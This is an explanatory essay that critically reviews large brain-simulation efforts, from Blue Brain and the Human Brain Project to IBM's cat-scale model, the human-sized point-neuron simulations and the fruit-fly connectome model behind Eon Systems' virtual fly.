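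| Model | Neurons | Synapses between them | Traced cells used as templates | Model neurons per template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cortical column (2015) | 31,000 | 37 million | 1,009 | 31 |
| Hippocampus CA1 (2024) | 456,380 | 821 million | 43 | 10,600 |
| Somatosensory cortex (2024–2026) | 4.2 million | 13.2 billion | 1,017 | 4,100 |

The models grew much faster than the number of measured cells they were based on. This matters less if neurons of the same type are close variants of each other, as the method assumes. For the large cortex model, Blue Brain also had to apply some measurements from mice to rats, some from adults to juveniles, and some from two areas of the somatosensory cortex to all of it.

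The cortex model nevertheless passed stricter tests than the column had. Isbister and colleagues fitted the synapses to recordings from pairs of cells and did not adjust them afterwards to match the network's activity. That left ten adjustable numbers. Nine set the strength of the input that different groups of neurons received from the parts of the brain not modelled, and the tenth set how noisy this input was. With one set of values, the model reproduced the firing rates in each layer, the timing (to within milliseconds) of responses to a simple stimulus, and the spread of activity from one area to the next. The team also recreated five published experiments, two of which had helped to set the ten numbers, so the other three were independent tests.

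The wiring rule, which inferred connections from neurons' shape and position, did less well. By then, a detailed electron-microscope map of mouse cortex had shown where several types of inhibitory neuron place their synapses. Reimann and colleagues found that the rule gave the right targets for one major type but not for two others, which are more selective. Parvalbumin neurons, for example, favour the area around the receiving cell's body. Rewiring the model to follow the map changed how the circuit behaved. Inhibitory neurons received more inhibition and needed more outside input to fire at realistic rates, and responses to a stimulus grew stronger in the upper layers and weaker in the lower ones.

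The hippocampus model had similar strengths and weaknesses. Romani and colleagues included the main input from the neighbouring region CA3 and the effects of acetylcholine, a chemical that changes how the whole circuit responds. They used the model to reproduce experimental findings on theta, a rhythm of 4 to 12 cycles a second that accompanies certain behaviour in living rats. The total number of synapses that each type of neuron makes matched the measurements only loosely. Diamantaki and Papoutsi (2024) call the model biologically realistic in their commentary, *Gather your neurons and model together*, and describe its purpose as a tool for the whole hippocampus community. That description is fair. The model helps researchers study a region that supports memory and navigation, but it did not perform either function itself.

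Blue Brain studied learning separately. In June 2022, it announced a simulation of the synaptic changes thought to underlie learning in the cortex (Blue Brain Project, *News and Press Releases*). Researchers later used the large cortex model to study plasticity. This was progress towards the update rules that the 2015 column lacked. But none of Blue Brain's detailed tissue models learned a task or controlled a body, so they offer no direct evidence of how much intelligence this approach can produce.

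### The predictions and "mission accomplished"

In 2006 Markram thought a highly accurate model of a column could be built within two years, a detailed model of the neocortex (nearly all of the cortex) within five, and a cellular model of an entire brain in about a decade. He did not say which species' brain would come first, but he thought detailed models of mammalian brains, including the human brain, were likely in the near future. He said he might be off by a decade or two.

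His argument that computers could cope depended on several hoped-for gains. Simulating 100 billion neurons at the column's level of detail needed about a million times the power of his Blue Gene. Better algorithms might save a factor of 100 to 1,000, reprogrammable chips up to 100, and custom chips another 10 to 100. The combined gain would be 100,000-fold to 10-million-fold. Simulating a human brain was therefore possible in principle with the technology of the day, but only if most of the gains were near the top of their ranges. The estimate also covered only computing, not how to obtain the data on human neurons and synapses.

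In July 2009 Markram was much less cautious. He told the TEDGlobal conference in Oxford that a human brain could be built within ten years, and joked that if the project succeeded, it would send a hologram to speak at TED.

| Markram's prediction | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Highly accurate column (2006) | 2008 | A "first draft" in 2015 |
| Detailed model of the neocortex (2006) | 2011 | Most of one sensory area of the rat cortex in 2024 |
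| Cellular model of a whole brain (2006) | About 2016 | Algorithms and a reference model for the mouse by the end of 2024, with simplified models of lesser-known areas |
| Human brain (2009) | 2019 | Initial draft of part of a human brain by the end of 2024 |

The largest published tissue model has 4.2 million neurons, about 6% as many as a mouse brain and 0.005% as many as a human brain. The 2006 forecast for a whole brain could in theory still come true, because Markram allowed a decade or two, but the 2009 promise failed.

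Blue Brain closed at the end of 2024. The Blue Brain Project's *Next Steps and Mission Accomplished* defines the project's success as overcoming most of the major obstacles to the semi-automated construction of model mouse brains and parts of rat and human brains. It notes that these models represent averages rather than exact twins of any individual brain. A closing statement by the project goes further, claiming that it developed all the main algorithms needed to build "biologically faithful digital copies of the brain", including ones for simulating the whole mouse brain. The statement also reports around 300 peer-reviewed papers and more than 18 million lines of code.

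There is a good case for taking Blue Brain seriously. In 2003 Guillen could not have explained how to turn a slice of brain into a working model. Blue Brain documented every step, automated most of them, and released the results so that others could check and improve them. It also found mistakes in published data by noticing where the data were inconsistent. Markram had planned from the start to open the project's tools to researchers worldwide in a second phase.

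The claim of biologically faithful copies is much harder to accept. The Blue Brain Project's *Blue Brain's Scientific Milestones* lists three papers as validating the digital tissue, but all three concern pieces of rat brain, not the whole mouse brain. The rule for inferring connections had failed for two major types of inhibitory neuron, and most of the models could not learn. The project delivered a method for building plausible digital brain tissue, which is a much smaller achievement than building a brain. It did not achieve its most ambitious aim of 2006, to trace how intelligence emerges.

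EPFL's *Blue Brain at Neuroscience 2024* (2024) lists what the project had gathered for a public platform: about a petabyte of data, over 5,000 traced neurons, more than 100,000 electrical recordings and a mouse brain atlas with an AI assistant. In 2025 a non-profit foundation, the Open Brain Institute, took over the work. It offers virtual laboratories where users can build and run their own models. Markram had also founded a company, Inait, to develop AI from brain simulation.

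### A billion-euro prize

Blue Brain got most of its funding from the Swiss federal government. Markram needed far more money to simulate a human brain, and he got it from the European Union. In January 2013 the European Commission chose two of six finalists in a contest for "flagship" research programmes. They were the Human Brain Project, led by Markram and coordinated by EPFL, and a project on graphene, a form of carbon a single atom thick. According to Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*, the EU intended both programmes to boost European industry, and the Human Brain Project was promised €1 billion.

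A contest of this kind favours large promises. The Commission fixed the size of the prize before anyone knew how much the science required, and applicants had to offer a goal big enough to occupy hundreds of researchers for ten years. Judges had to compare brain research with proposals from other fields, and the winners would receive much of the money long before anyone could check whether they had met their goal. A simulated human brain suited the contest because it was easy to understand, appealed to both medicine and the computer industry, and could plausibly use a billion euros. In 2013 Blue Brain had not yet published its refined model of a single rat column. A proposal to finish and test that model first would have fitted the evidence much better, but it would not have needed a billion euros.

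The contest is only partly to blame, since Markram had made his promise more than three years before the award. But it turned a bold claim made at a conference into what a major European programme was publicly known for.

The project was more careful in writing. In a 2012 statement, the Human Brain Project said its goal was to "lay the technical foundation for a new model of ICT-based brain research" (ICT is information and communication technology). It hoped this would contribute to a new understanding of the brain, new treatments and brain-like computers. A programme could meet that goal without simulating a human brain. Supporters could later point to the written goal, while critics remembered Markram's promise of a simulated human brain.

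### The 2014 protest

The project began work in October 2013 and was in trouble within a year. While the Commission was reviewing plans for the second, larger phase, the project's executive board proposed drastic cuts to experimental and cognitive neuroscience. The rest looked to many neuroscientists like an expensive computing and database programme.

On 7 July 2014 a group of European researchers published an *Open message to the European Commission concerning the Human Brain Project* (2014). They called the goal of understanding the brain noble and worth a large public investment, but wrote that the project had been "controversial and divisive" from the beginning. New Electronics' *Human Brain Project comes under fire from European researchers* reports their main demand, that the Commission examine the science and management very carefully before renewing the funding. Within three days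 more than 500 scientists had signed and threatened to boycott the programme, according to Science|Business' *Brainstorm* (2014). The number of signatures later passed 750.

In Scientific American's *Neuroscientists Threaten to Boycott the Human Brain Project*, the neuroscientist Zach Mainen, one of the critics, described the project as a narrow information technology effort that, "contrary to how it was sold", had no realistic plan for understanding brain function. He objected that the project had won its money with one goal and was pursuing another, but he did not object to computer models as such.

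Many critics also thought that neuroscientists needed to do much more basic research before anyone could usefully simulate a brain. Markram had argued since 2006 that modellers should not wait for complete data, because an incomplete model shows which measurements are missing and so guides experiments. The 2015 column gave him some support by revealing that the published cell counts were too low. But his team could correct that error by counting cells in fresh rat tissue. Researchers have far fewer recordings from human brains and far fewer opportunities to make new ones, so a human model would contain many more guesses that nobody could readily check.

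The project replied that the letter had "saddened" its members and divided the effort to understand the brain, as New Electronics reported in *Human Brain Project responds to open letter*. It acknowledged that the signatories had important concerns and invited them to a scientific discussion. On 18 July the Commission said it was confident that the project would satisfy the objections, according to European Sources Online's *EC ‘confident’ in human brain project*.

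That did not end the dispute, and the project agreed to mediation under Wolfgang Marquardt, head of the Jülich research centre in Germany. The mediators reported in March 2015 and largely sided with the critics. They wanted cognitive and systems neuroscience back in the core programme, simpler management and more realistic public statements about what the project could achieve. They also objected that EPFL coordinated the project and helped decide where the money went while receiving part of it. By then the project's board had voted to dissolve the three-member executive committee that included Markram. He lost control of the Human Brain Project but continued to run Blue Brain.

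### From a simulated brain to shared tools

Katrin Amunts, a German neuroscientist known for her maps of the human brain, became scientific director of the Human Brain Project in 2016. Under her, the project concentrated on building shared tools for neuroscientists. The main product is EBRAINS, an online research infrastructure that offers brain atlases, data, simulation software and access to neuromorphic computers, whose hardware is partly based on how neurons work.

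The project received less than the headline figure. Scientific American reports a total of €607 million, including €406 million from the EU and contributions from partners. The EU released its share over four phases, and laboratories competed for grants in each. The review between phases had given protesters their opportunity in 2014 and was probably the scheme's best safeguard. *Pioneering Digital Neuroscience*, the Human Brain Project's own final account, reports more than 500 researchers at 155 institutions in 19 countries, and over 3,000 publications.

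Independent experts who evaluated the project after it ended in September 2023 concluded that it had significantly advanced neuroscience, according to EBRAINS's *Independent expert report*. They praised its atlases, simulation platforms, medical applications and neuromorphic computing. EBRAINS has an obvious interest in publicising this verdict, but the achievements it lists are real. They meet the written goal of 2012 quite well, although they do not include a cellular simulation of a human brain.

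The European Commission emphasises medicine in its account of the results. It describes better methods in Milan for treating people who have lost consciousness, and a technology developed in Amsterdam that restores some sight to the blind. Both are experimental and clinical research, much closer to the work the executive board had wanted to cut in 2014 than to a simulated brain.

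## IBM's cat-sized cortex model and the larger simulations since

On 18 November 2009 a group led by the computer scientist Dharmendra Modha at IBM's Almaden research centre in California announced a simulation with more neurons and synapses than the cortex of a cat. The US defence research agency DARPA funded the work through SyNAPSE, a programme to build electronics with some of the brain's abilities. IBM had also been Markram's partner since 2005, so the company was now involved in two competing brain simulations.

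### Sixteen bytes per synapse

*The cat is out of the bag* (Ananthanarayanan, Esser and colleagues, 2009) describes two runs of IBM's simulator, C2. The first simulated 1.6 billion neurons and 8.87 trillion synapses, and the second simulated 900 million neurons and 9 trillion synapses. Both filled the memory of Dawn, a Blue Gene/P supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory with 147,456 processors and 144 terabytes of main memory.

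C2 used point neurons, but its synapses were somewhat more detailed. They simulated four major types of channel found in the cortex, delayed each spike by the time it would take to travel along the axon, and grew stronger or weaker according to a learning rule. The model covered the cortex and the thalamus. Much of its wiring followed a statistical map from a detailed study of cat cortex, which showed how often one type of cell connects to another but not which cells were connected in any individual cat.

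Dividing the memory by the number of synapses shows how little the program could store about each one:

144 trillion bytes ÷ 8.87 trillion synapses ≈ 16 bytes per synapse

Identifying one neuron among 1.6 billion takes 31 bits, or nearly 4 bytes. In a simple layout, the remaining 12 bytes would have to hold the synapse's strength, its delay and any values the learning rule needed. The neurons and the messages between them also took up memory. Sixteen bytes per synapse was far more realistic than the one byte planned for CCortex, but it allowed only a handful of numbers. A real synapse also has receptors and signalling molecules whose state can change over hours or days, and C2 had no room for them.

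Modha (2009) reports that the simulation generally ran 100 to 1,000 times slower than real time, and 83 times slower at best. In the press release *First Full-Scale Simulation of Cat-Size Cortex is a Gordon Bell Prize Winner*, Vu (2009) called this speed "near real-time", which is hard to justify. Modha's smaller models of 2006 and 2007, the larger of which was the size of a rat's cortex, had run only ten times slower than real time, but they used time steps of one millisecond, ten times as long as those in the 2009 model.

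Modha forecast that a model of a human-sized cortex might run in nearly real time by 2019. By his figures, the cat-sized model was 4.5% of the size of a human cortex and ran on a machine delivering about half a petaflop (a petaflop is 10^15 FLOP/s). A full-sized model would therefore need about 22 times the memory, or 3.2 petabytes. The computer would have to be 22 times as fast to handle the larger size and 83 times as fast again to reach real time. That is about 1,800 times as fast overall, or 0.9 exaflops (an exaflop is 1,000 petaflops). Modha rounded these requirements up to 4 petabytes and 1 exaflop and extended the trend in supercomputer speeds by ten years. The trend slowed, and no publicly ranked machine reached an exaflop until 2022.

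Modha's group fed the model a stimulus in the shape of the IBM logo and watched activity spread through the layers and regions. Modha said the pattern resembled recordings from real brains. In other runs, the network alternated between active and quiet periods, as the cortex often does in sleep. Blue Brain's far more detailed 2015 column did not reproduce that alternation. Modha warned viewers of the logo film that the simulator was "NOT learning the IBM logo". Its synapses could change, but he did not report that it had learned any task.

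### The quarrel with Markram

The group won a Gordon Bell Prize, a leading award in supercomputing, the day after the announcement. Within days Markram wrote to Bernard Meyerson, IBM's chief technology officer, copying many reporters. He called the result a "scam" and "nowhere near a cat-scale brain simulation". He objected that Modha's neurons lacked the branches and ion channels of real ones.

Modha had been fairly frank about what the model could not do. In the announcement, he wrote that the rat-scale simulation "does not sniff cheese" and that the cat-scale one does not chase the rat. He described C2 as a tool for studying the brain, and said neuroscience could not yet provide a recipe for wiring up a cognitive system. According to IEEE Spectrum's *The Cat Brain Cliff Notes* (2009), he corrected every journalist who interviewed him, saying he had made a cat-scale simulation, not a cat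 brain. But a paper with a cat in its title and a press release about simulating perception, action and cognition made the misunderstanding likely.

The result was a genuine computing achievement. Ben Chandler, a doctoral student at Boston University who worked for a rival SyNAPSE team, told IEEE Spectrum that he did not think other neural simulators could handle so many processors or so much memory. He was impressed that the workload varied by only 0.3% between processor cores. An uneven split would have left most of the machine idle until the slowest cores finished.

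In Scientific American's *When Will We Be Able to Build Brains Like Ours?*, the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski did not side with either Modha or Markram, and placed their models at opposite extremes. Modha's simplified neurons might leave out something essential, while the details of Markram's realistic ones are nearly endless and many are unknown. He suggested that the two compare their models directly to find out how much function is lost by simplifying. He thought both simulations looked far more like sleep rhythms or epilepsy than like a cat's behaviour, since neither had senses or muscles. They also lacked the cerebellum and the amygdala, which helps to create emotional states. He noted that Markram's promise of a human brain and Modha's forecast were both for 2019, and expected the result to resemble at best a baby's brain, "or perhaps a psychotic one".

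Sebastian Seung, who studies connectomes, thought that Markram's letter had damaged both projects. In Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*, he wrote that anyone can solve a huge number of equations and say the result is like a brain, and asked how outsiders could tell that Markram was not a scammer too. Seung gave Blue Brain credit for its realistic neurons but thought its greatest weakness was the lack of a well-defined test of success. It also had no connectome and guessed its connections by a rule. Seung expected researchers to find more violations of that rule, and they did.

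Seung's objection was better than Markram's. Blue Brain's simulated column had realistic neurons, but like IBM's model, it didn't behave like a cat or a rat, which suggests that realistic neurons are not enough to make a model of a brain.

### What would count as modelling a cat?

The number of neurons and synapses is a very weak test of a brain model. Randomly reconnecting all the synapses in a perfect model of a cat's cortex would leave both numbers unchanged, but the model would lose the cat's abilities. Matching general rhythms is only a slightly better test, because many different networks produce waves and alternate between activity and silence.

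A more convincing model would predict something about cats that its builders had not put into it, such as how the rest of the cortex responds when an experimenter silences one group of cells. Zanichelli and colleagues want such tests for all brain emulations, along with tests of behaviour in a simulated or robotic body, and report that the field still has no standard set. To chase a rat, the model would need eyes, limbs and the parts of the brain outside the cortex that Sejnowski listed. It would also have to learn, and although C2 could change the strength of a synapse, Seung pointed out that real brains also create and remove synapses and grow new branches.

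No simulation came close to meeting these standards in 2009. IEEE Spectrum noted that nobody had yet simulated even a fruit fly reacting to a drink of sugar water.

### IBM turns to chips

DARPA's SyNAPSE program aimed to develop hardware, not to simulate a cat. Three teams, led by IBM, Hewlett-Packard and the research company HRL, competed to design it. A brain runs on about 20 watts, and IBM hoped to build compact chips that could interpret streams of data from cameras and other sensors using similarly little power. C2 let IBM's engineers test chip designs in software before building them. Modha described the cat-scale run as equivalent to 1,000 future chips, each with a million neurons and 10 billion synapses.

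TrueNorth, the chip that IBM unveiled in 2014, had a million neurons and 256 million synapses. It computed with spikes and used very little power, but it could not learn by itself, so engineers trained networks on ordinary computers and then loaded them onto the chip. Its successor, NorthPole, announced in 2023, does not use spiking neurons. The main idea carried over from the brain is placing memory beside the computing circuits, which saves the time and energy of moving data around. NorthPole runs conventional neural networks that are already trained, and IBM has demonstrated it on image recognition and language models. A programme that began by imitating the cortex thus ended up producing hardware for purpose-built AI. The cat-scale simulation helped IBM design the early hardware, but IBM did not derive an algorithm for thinking from it.

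### A human number of neurons

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai built a simulation that reached the size of a human brain. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2022; journal publication 2024) describes a network of 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses, running on 14,012 graphics processors (GPUs). About 69 billion of the neurons are in the cerebellum, which Guillen had mostly left out of CCortex. The funders included Chinese national science programmes and the city of Shanghai.

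The neurons are leaky integrate-and-fire models. The wiring comes from MRI scans of one of the researchers, which divide his brain into about 24,000 small blocks. The team gave each block neurons in proportion to its grey matter, and a block of cortex contains more than 800,000 model neurons on average. To estimate the connections between blocks, the team used a type of MRI that tracks how water spreads along nerve fibres. This method can show that two regions are connected but not which way the signals travel. Within each block of cortex, the wiring follows a layered template based on work in cats. The model therefore copies the large-scale layout of one man's brain but not its individual connections, which are guesses.

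Each neuron in the model has about 560 synapses on average. Schons puts the real number at five to ten times that. The simulation runs more slowly when neurons fire more often, because every spike adds work for the processors and the network between them. One second of brain activity took 65 seconds to compute at an average of 7 spikes per neuron per second, and 119 seconds at 30. According to Schons, the run covered about five minutes of brain activity. At the slower speed, that would take about ten hours to compute.

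Lu and colleagues compared the model with the author's brain in two ways. In the first, he lay at rest in a functional MRI scanner, which measures changes in blood oxygen that rise and fall with the activity of nearby neurons over several seconds. The team calculated the signal that the model's spikes would produce and repeatedly adjusted the strengths of its synapses to bring this signal closer to the real one. Weather forecasters use related methods to update their models with new observations. The average correlation between the simulated and real signals reached 0.93, where 1 is a perfect match.

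The team adjusted the model using the same recording that they then compared it with, so 0.93 measures how well the model can follow a signal rather than how well it can predict one. The fitting also used a smaller version with 200 million neurons and 100 synapses per neuron, and Lu and colleagues scaled the fitted values up for the full network. They argue that a network of any larger size can reproduce the signals equally well. If so, the match is no evidence that the other 85.8 billion neurons contribute anything.

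In the second, more demanding comparison, the author looked at 30 pictures and rated how pleasant each one was from 0 to 10. No one knew how to convert a picture into spikes for the model, so the team worked out what input would make its primary visual area match the activity recorded in the author's, fed in that input, and let the activity spread. The correlation with his real brain was about 0.98 in the visual area, where the team had forced the match, 0.53 on average across the brain, and only 0.35 in the brainstem. Regions with more connections to the visual area matched better, which suggests that the large-scale wiring accounted for some of the match.

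The team then tried to predict the author's ratings from the model's activity. It fitted a statistical formula that linked activity in his real brain to his ratings, and applied the formula to the simulated activity. The predicted ratings correlated with the real ones at 0.575, which accounts for about a third of the variation. This is a real result, but the model did not judge any pictures. The author's visual cortex had processed them, and the formula converted the model's activity into a score. The team also seems to have fitted the formula on the same 30 trials it used for the test, which tends to make predictions look better than they would on new pictures.

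In 2026, a simulation by Sun Yat-sen University doubled the number of synapses to 100 trillion, connecting 86 billion point neurons (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, *CerebroSim*, 2026). It ran on 18,432 nodes of LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen, using 11.2 million processor cores. The wiring again comes from MRI, and the strengths and delays of the synapses are drawn at random from a bell curve. Feng and colleagues do not give the simulation's speed relative to real time.

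The simulation sustained 24.4 petaflops, about 1% of those nodes' peak performance. Most of the difficulty lies in moving data, because neurons send tiny messages to targets scattered all over the machine. The average message was 357 bytes, while the network works efficiently with packets of several thousand bytes. The team's program bundles messages going the same way and sends spikes during the natural delay before they arrive, while other calculations continue.

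A program normally has to store every synapse, as IBM's did at 16 bytes each. CerebroSim can save memory by recreating a neuron's synapses with a random-number generator whenever the neuron fires, starting from the same seed so that it gets the same synapses every time. Together with a more compact index, this cut memory use to 22% of the usual amount in a test on a small part of the brain. The method works because the synapses are random and never change. If the model learned something, the program would have to store each altered strength, and much of the saving would be lost. Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025) write in *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* that the Fudan program does not store information on individual synapses either.

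Feng and colleagues left out plasticity because they thought there was too little biological evidence to set its parameters across a whole brain. They show the firing of 5,638 neurons in a "normal" and an "epileptic" version of the model and describe the epileptic one as less stable. They do not compare either version with recordings from people. They also acknowledge an "apparent mismatch" between the output of such simulations and functional MRI signals.

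### A mouse cortex with branches

In November 2025, the Allen Institute in Seattle and the University of Electro-Communications in Tokyo presented a simulation of the whole mouse cortex that prioritized detail over the number of neurons. It had 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses in 86 regions, and ran on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. The US National Institutes of Health and several Japanese funders paid for the research, according to the University of Electro-Communications' *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations is Changing How We* (2025).

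Each neuron is a branching tree of several hundred electrical compartments, for a total of about 2 billion or more. The model therefore has at least as many parts to update as IBM's had neurons. The developers' website, Neulite's *Publication*, identifies the neurons as "perisomatic" models. In these, the channels that produce spikes are at the cell body, and the dendrites only conduct current passively. The model includes the shape of the dendrites but not the local spikes that real dendrites can generate.

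The cells' properties come from the Allen Institute's database of recorded neurons, and their wiring from its atlas of connections between regions of the mouse brain, according to the institute's *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations is Changing How We*. The atlas shows which areas send fibres to which, but does not map individual synapses. The simulation took at most 32 seconds for each second of brain time. Anton Arkhipov, who led the Allen Institute's side, told GeekWire (2025) that even much smaller models with this much detail often run thousands of times slower than real time.

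Comparing the mouse model with a model of the macaque monkey's visual cortex gives an idea of how much computing the detail requires. The macaque model has 4.1 million point neurons and 24.2 billion synapses, nearly as many synapses as the mouse model. Golosio and colleagues ran it on 32 GPUs, 15 times slower than real time. The mouse simulation had about twice as many neurons, ran at half the speed, and used 145,728 of Fugaku's nodes. The machines are too different for an exact comparison, but most of the extra computing went into simulating the shape and electrical behaviour of each cell.

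Whether that is worthwhile depends on the research question. A researcher who wants to know how a faulty ion channel causes seizures needs a model with ion channels, and the Allen Institute hopes to study epilepsy and Alzheimer's disease with such models. The published demonstration showed the cortex at rest. The model had no plasticity, none of the chemicals that adjust whole circuits, and no detailed input from the senses. Arkhipov stressed that a model can run on a supercomputer and still be incomplete or inaccurate, and presented the work as proof that such simulations are technically feasible. He thought Fugaku could simulate a whole macaque brain, with 6 billion neurons, but said that making the simulation realistic would take much more experimental data.

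### Neuron count and ability

| | IBM (2009) | Fudan (2024) | Fugaku (2025) | CerebroSim (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 1.6 billion | 86 billion | 9 million | 86 billion |
| Synapses per neuron | 5,500 | 560 | 2,900 | 1,160 |
| Neuron type | Point | Point | Multi-compartment | Point |
| Source of wiring | Statistics from cat cortex | MRI of one person | Atlas of mouse brain regions | MRI |
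| Seconds to compute one second | 83 to 1,000 | 65 to 119 | Up to 32 | Not given |
| Plasticity | Yes | No | No | No |
| Tasks performed unaided | None | None | None | None |

The largest of these models have nearly 10,000 times as many neurons as the smallest, but none of them could recognise an object, choose an action or remember anything useful. The number of neurons in a simulation is therefore almost useless as a measure of its cognitive ability. It mostly reflects the size of the computer and how much the programmers were willing to simplify.

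Size does matter. As the neuroscientist Richard Granger told IEEE Spectrum, mammals with big brains can do far more than those with small ones. But their brains start with wiring shaped by evolution and then learn for years. Artificial neural networks also tend to improve as they grow, if they are trained. A larger network can hold more knowledge and skill, but these have to come from evolution or learning. The human-sized simulations had random synapses and no means of learning, so they were not a fair test of whether 86 billion point neurons can think.

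Accurate wiring can make a much smaller model more capable. In 2024 researchers published a model of the fruit fly's brain with about 140,000 simple neurons, connected according to a real fly's connectome. When they stimulated its taste neurons as sugar would, the activity spread to the neurons that control feeding. Nobody could pass a test like this in 2009, even though IBM's cat-sized cortex model had more than 10,000 times as many neurons.

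## The fruit fly: from wiring diagram to a claimed upload

Biologists published a wiring diagram of the worm *C. elegans* in 1986, and modellers are still trying to build a working simulation of the worm from it. BAAIWorm, a 2024 model from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, links simulated neurons to a simulated body and reproduces the worm's basic movements. The model's synapses never change, so it cannot learn. The worm is also hard to model even though it has only about 300 neurons. When researchers measured how activity spreads in living worms, the wiring diagram alone predicted it poorly, partly because some chemical signals bypass the synapses.

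The fruit fly, *Drosophila melanogaster*, has several hundred times as many neurons, but modellers have so far got more out of its wiring. In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a connectome of an adult female's brain, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses. Software traced the neurons, and people spent 33 person-years correcting the first version, according to the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*

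### A brain model with one adjustable number

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned this map into a running model in about the simplest way possible. Every neuron is the same leaky integrate-and-fire unit, with a resting voltage of −52 millivolts and a membrane time constant of 20 milliseconds. In place of a steady current, each neuron has an input g, measured in millivolts, which fades with a time constant τ of 5 milliseconds:

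dg/dt = −g / τ

When a neuron fires, the program waits 1.8 milliseconds and then adds an amount w to the g of each neuron it connects to:

w = 0.275 millivolts × number of synapses × (+1 or −1)

A connection with 20 synapses is therefore 20 times as strong as a connection with one. Whether it excites or inhibits depends on the neurotransmitter, which another program predicts from how the synapses look in the microscope images. Neurons that release GABA or glutamate inhibit their targets, and all others excite them. A neuron fires at −45 millivolts, which is 7 millivolts above its resting voltage. By these numbers, one excitatory synapse raises the voltage of a resting neuron by at most 0.04 millivolts, so about 160 have to act at once to make it fire.

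The team tuned only the 0.275 and took the other constants from earlier studies of flies. They chose 0.275 so that stimulating the sugar-sensing neurons 100 times a second drove a motor neuron called MN9 to about 80% of its maximum firing rate. MN9 lifts the largest segment of the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube.

The team activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons at different rates. At the lowest rate 45 neurons responded, and at the highest 455 did, including several that move the proboscis. The team then randomly shuffled the connection strengths. MN9 fired in every run with the real strengths, but in only 1 of 100 runs with shuffled ones. The result therefore depended on the fly's actual wiring, not just on the network's overall statistics.

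Earlier experiments had identified ten types of neuron that respond to sugar and can make a fly extend its proboscis. The model correctly predicted that all ten would respond to sugar, and eight of them activated MN9 in the model. Flies need five of the ten types to start feeding on sugar, and the model identified three of those five.

The model made other predictions before the experiments were done. Researchers had suggested that one group of taste neurons attracts flies to mildly salty food. In the model, these neurons instead suppressed MN9, but could not silence it when the sugar signal was strong. The team then used light to activate the same neurons in living flies and found both effects. In the circuit for cleaning the antennae, two groups of touch-sensitive neurons connect directly to the same cell, with 103 and 78 synapses. The model predicted that only the first group would excite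 the cell strongly, although someone counting synapses would probably have expected both to. Recordings from flies confirmed the model's prediction.

Some of the errors have likely explanations. A cell type called Phantom makes real flies extend the proboscis, probably by inhibiting another inhibitory neuron. The model's neurons are silent until something stimulates them, so Phantom had nothing to inhibit. Another type, Usnea, appears to depend on neuropeptides, signalling chemicals that the model doesn't include. The model also leaves out hunger and plasticity. It treats dopamine as an ordinary excitatory signal, although in real flies dopamine changes how circuits respond and contributes to learning.

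### What the 91% measures

Shiu and colleagues tested 164 of the model's predictions in experiments and found that 91% were right. The predictions included whether a neuron responds to water and whether silencing it stops a fly from extending its proboscis. The figure does not measure how much of a fly's behaviour the model reproduces, and it does not cover walking or navigation.

Most of the 164 predictions came from a single experiment. The team activated 106 types of neuron one at a time, in the model and in living flies, and checked whether the proboscis lifted:

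| | Lifted in real flies | Did not lift |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted lifting | 10 | 1 |
| Model predicted no lifting | 4 | 91 |

The model was right 101 times out of 106, or 95%, which is probably the source of the 95% figure that also appeared in the press. But most neurons in this test do not move the proboscis, so answering "no" every time would have scored 87%. The better evidence is that the model found 10 of the 14 neuron types that do move it, with one false alarm. On the remaining predictions it was right 84% of the time.

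Reporters sometimes overstated what the number meant. Gizmodo, citing the start-up Eon Systems, described it as the accuracy with which virtual neurons match the firing of neurons in a real fly's brain. Shiu and colleagues did not make this comparison across the brain, and they warned that the model's absolute firing rates were unlikely to be accurate.

Neuron counts for the 2024 model conflict because they come from different releases of the FlyWire map. The model used an earlier release with 127,400 corrected neurons, which its developers rounded to "more than 125,000". Many descriptions of the model instead give about 140,000, because the finished map has 139,255. All of these figures refer to the brain of the same fly.

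### Eon's virtual fly

Philip Shiu later joined Eon Systems, a San Francisco company that wants to emulate human brains. In early March 2026 its co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross posted a video of a virtual fly walking towards slices of banana, stopping to clean its antennae, and then eating, with a cloud of flickering neurons shown beside it. On 8 March the chief executive, Michael Andregg, called the fly "a real uploaded animal" with "91% behavior accuracy" in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (2026). The 91% figure came from the 2024 tests, which involved no virtual body.

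Two days later, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explained how the fly worked. The program repeats four steps:

1. An event in the virtual world, such as a leg touching sugar, switches on the matching sensory neurons in the brain model.
2. The brain model calculates 15 milliseconds of activity.
3. The program reads the activity of a few chosen neurons and turns it into simple commands, such as a speed or a turn.
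4. The virtual body carries out the commands for 15 milliseconds, which changes what the fly senses.

The brain model is essentially the one from 2024. The body is NeuroMechFly, an existing model with 87 joints, based on an X-ray scan of a fly and running in a physics simulator. Eon chose by hand which neurons to connect to it and how strongly each should act:

| Behaviour | Sensory neurons switched on | Neurons read out |
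|---|---|---|
| Turning | Taste | DNa01 and DNa02 |
| Walking forward | Taste | oDN1 |
| Cleaning the antennae | Touch, triggered by virtual dust | Antennal descending neurons |
| Feeding | Taste, on the legs and proboscis | MN9 |

Control programs in the body model, not these neurons, determine how each leg joint moves. Their developers had trained them to imitate real flies. In a living fly, more than 1,000 descending neurons carry signals from the brain to the ventral nerve cord, the insect counterpart of the spinal cord, where other circuits coordinate the legs. The FlyWire map doesn't include the nerve cord, so Eon had no wiring to copy for this part.

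The fly's vision contributed even less. Eon fed in visual input from a separate model of the fly's visual system, but described the resulting activity as "somewhat decorative" because it had little influence on what the fly did. The brain model did contain neurons that respond to an approaching object and trigger escape, but Eon had not yet connected them to the body.

Eon Systems compared its approach to predicting a car's path from the steering wheel and pedals without simulating the engine. That is reasonable, since a brain does send fairly general commands to the nerve cord. But it means the video can only be evidence about those commands, which were easy to choose in this case. A short script that made the fly clean itself when dusty, eat when touching sugar and otherwise walk towards the food would have produced a similar video.

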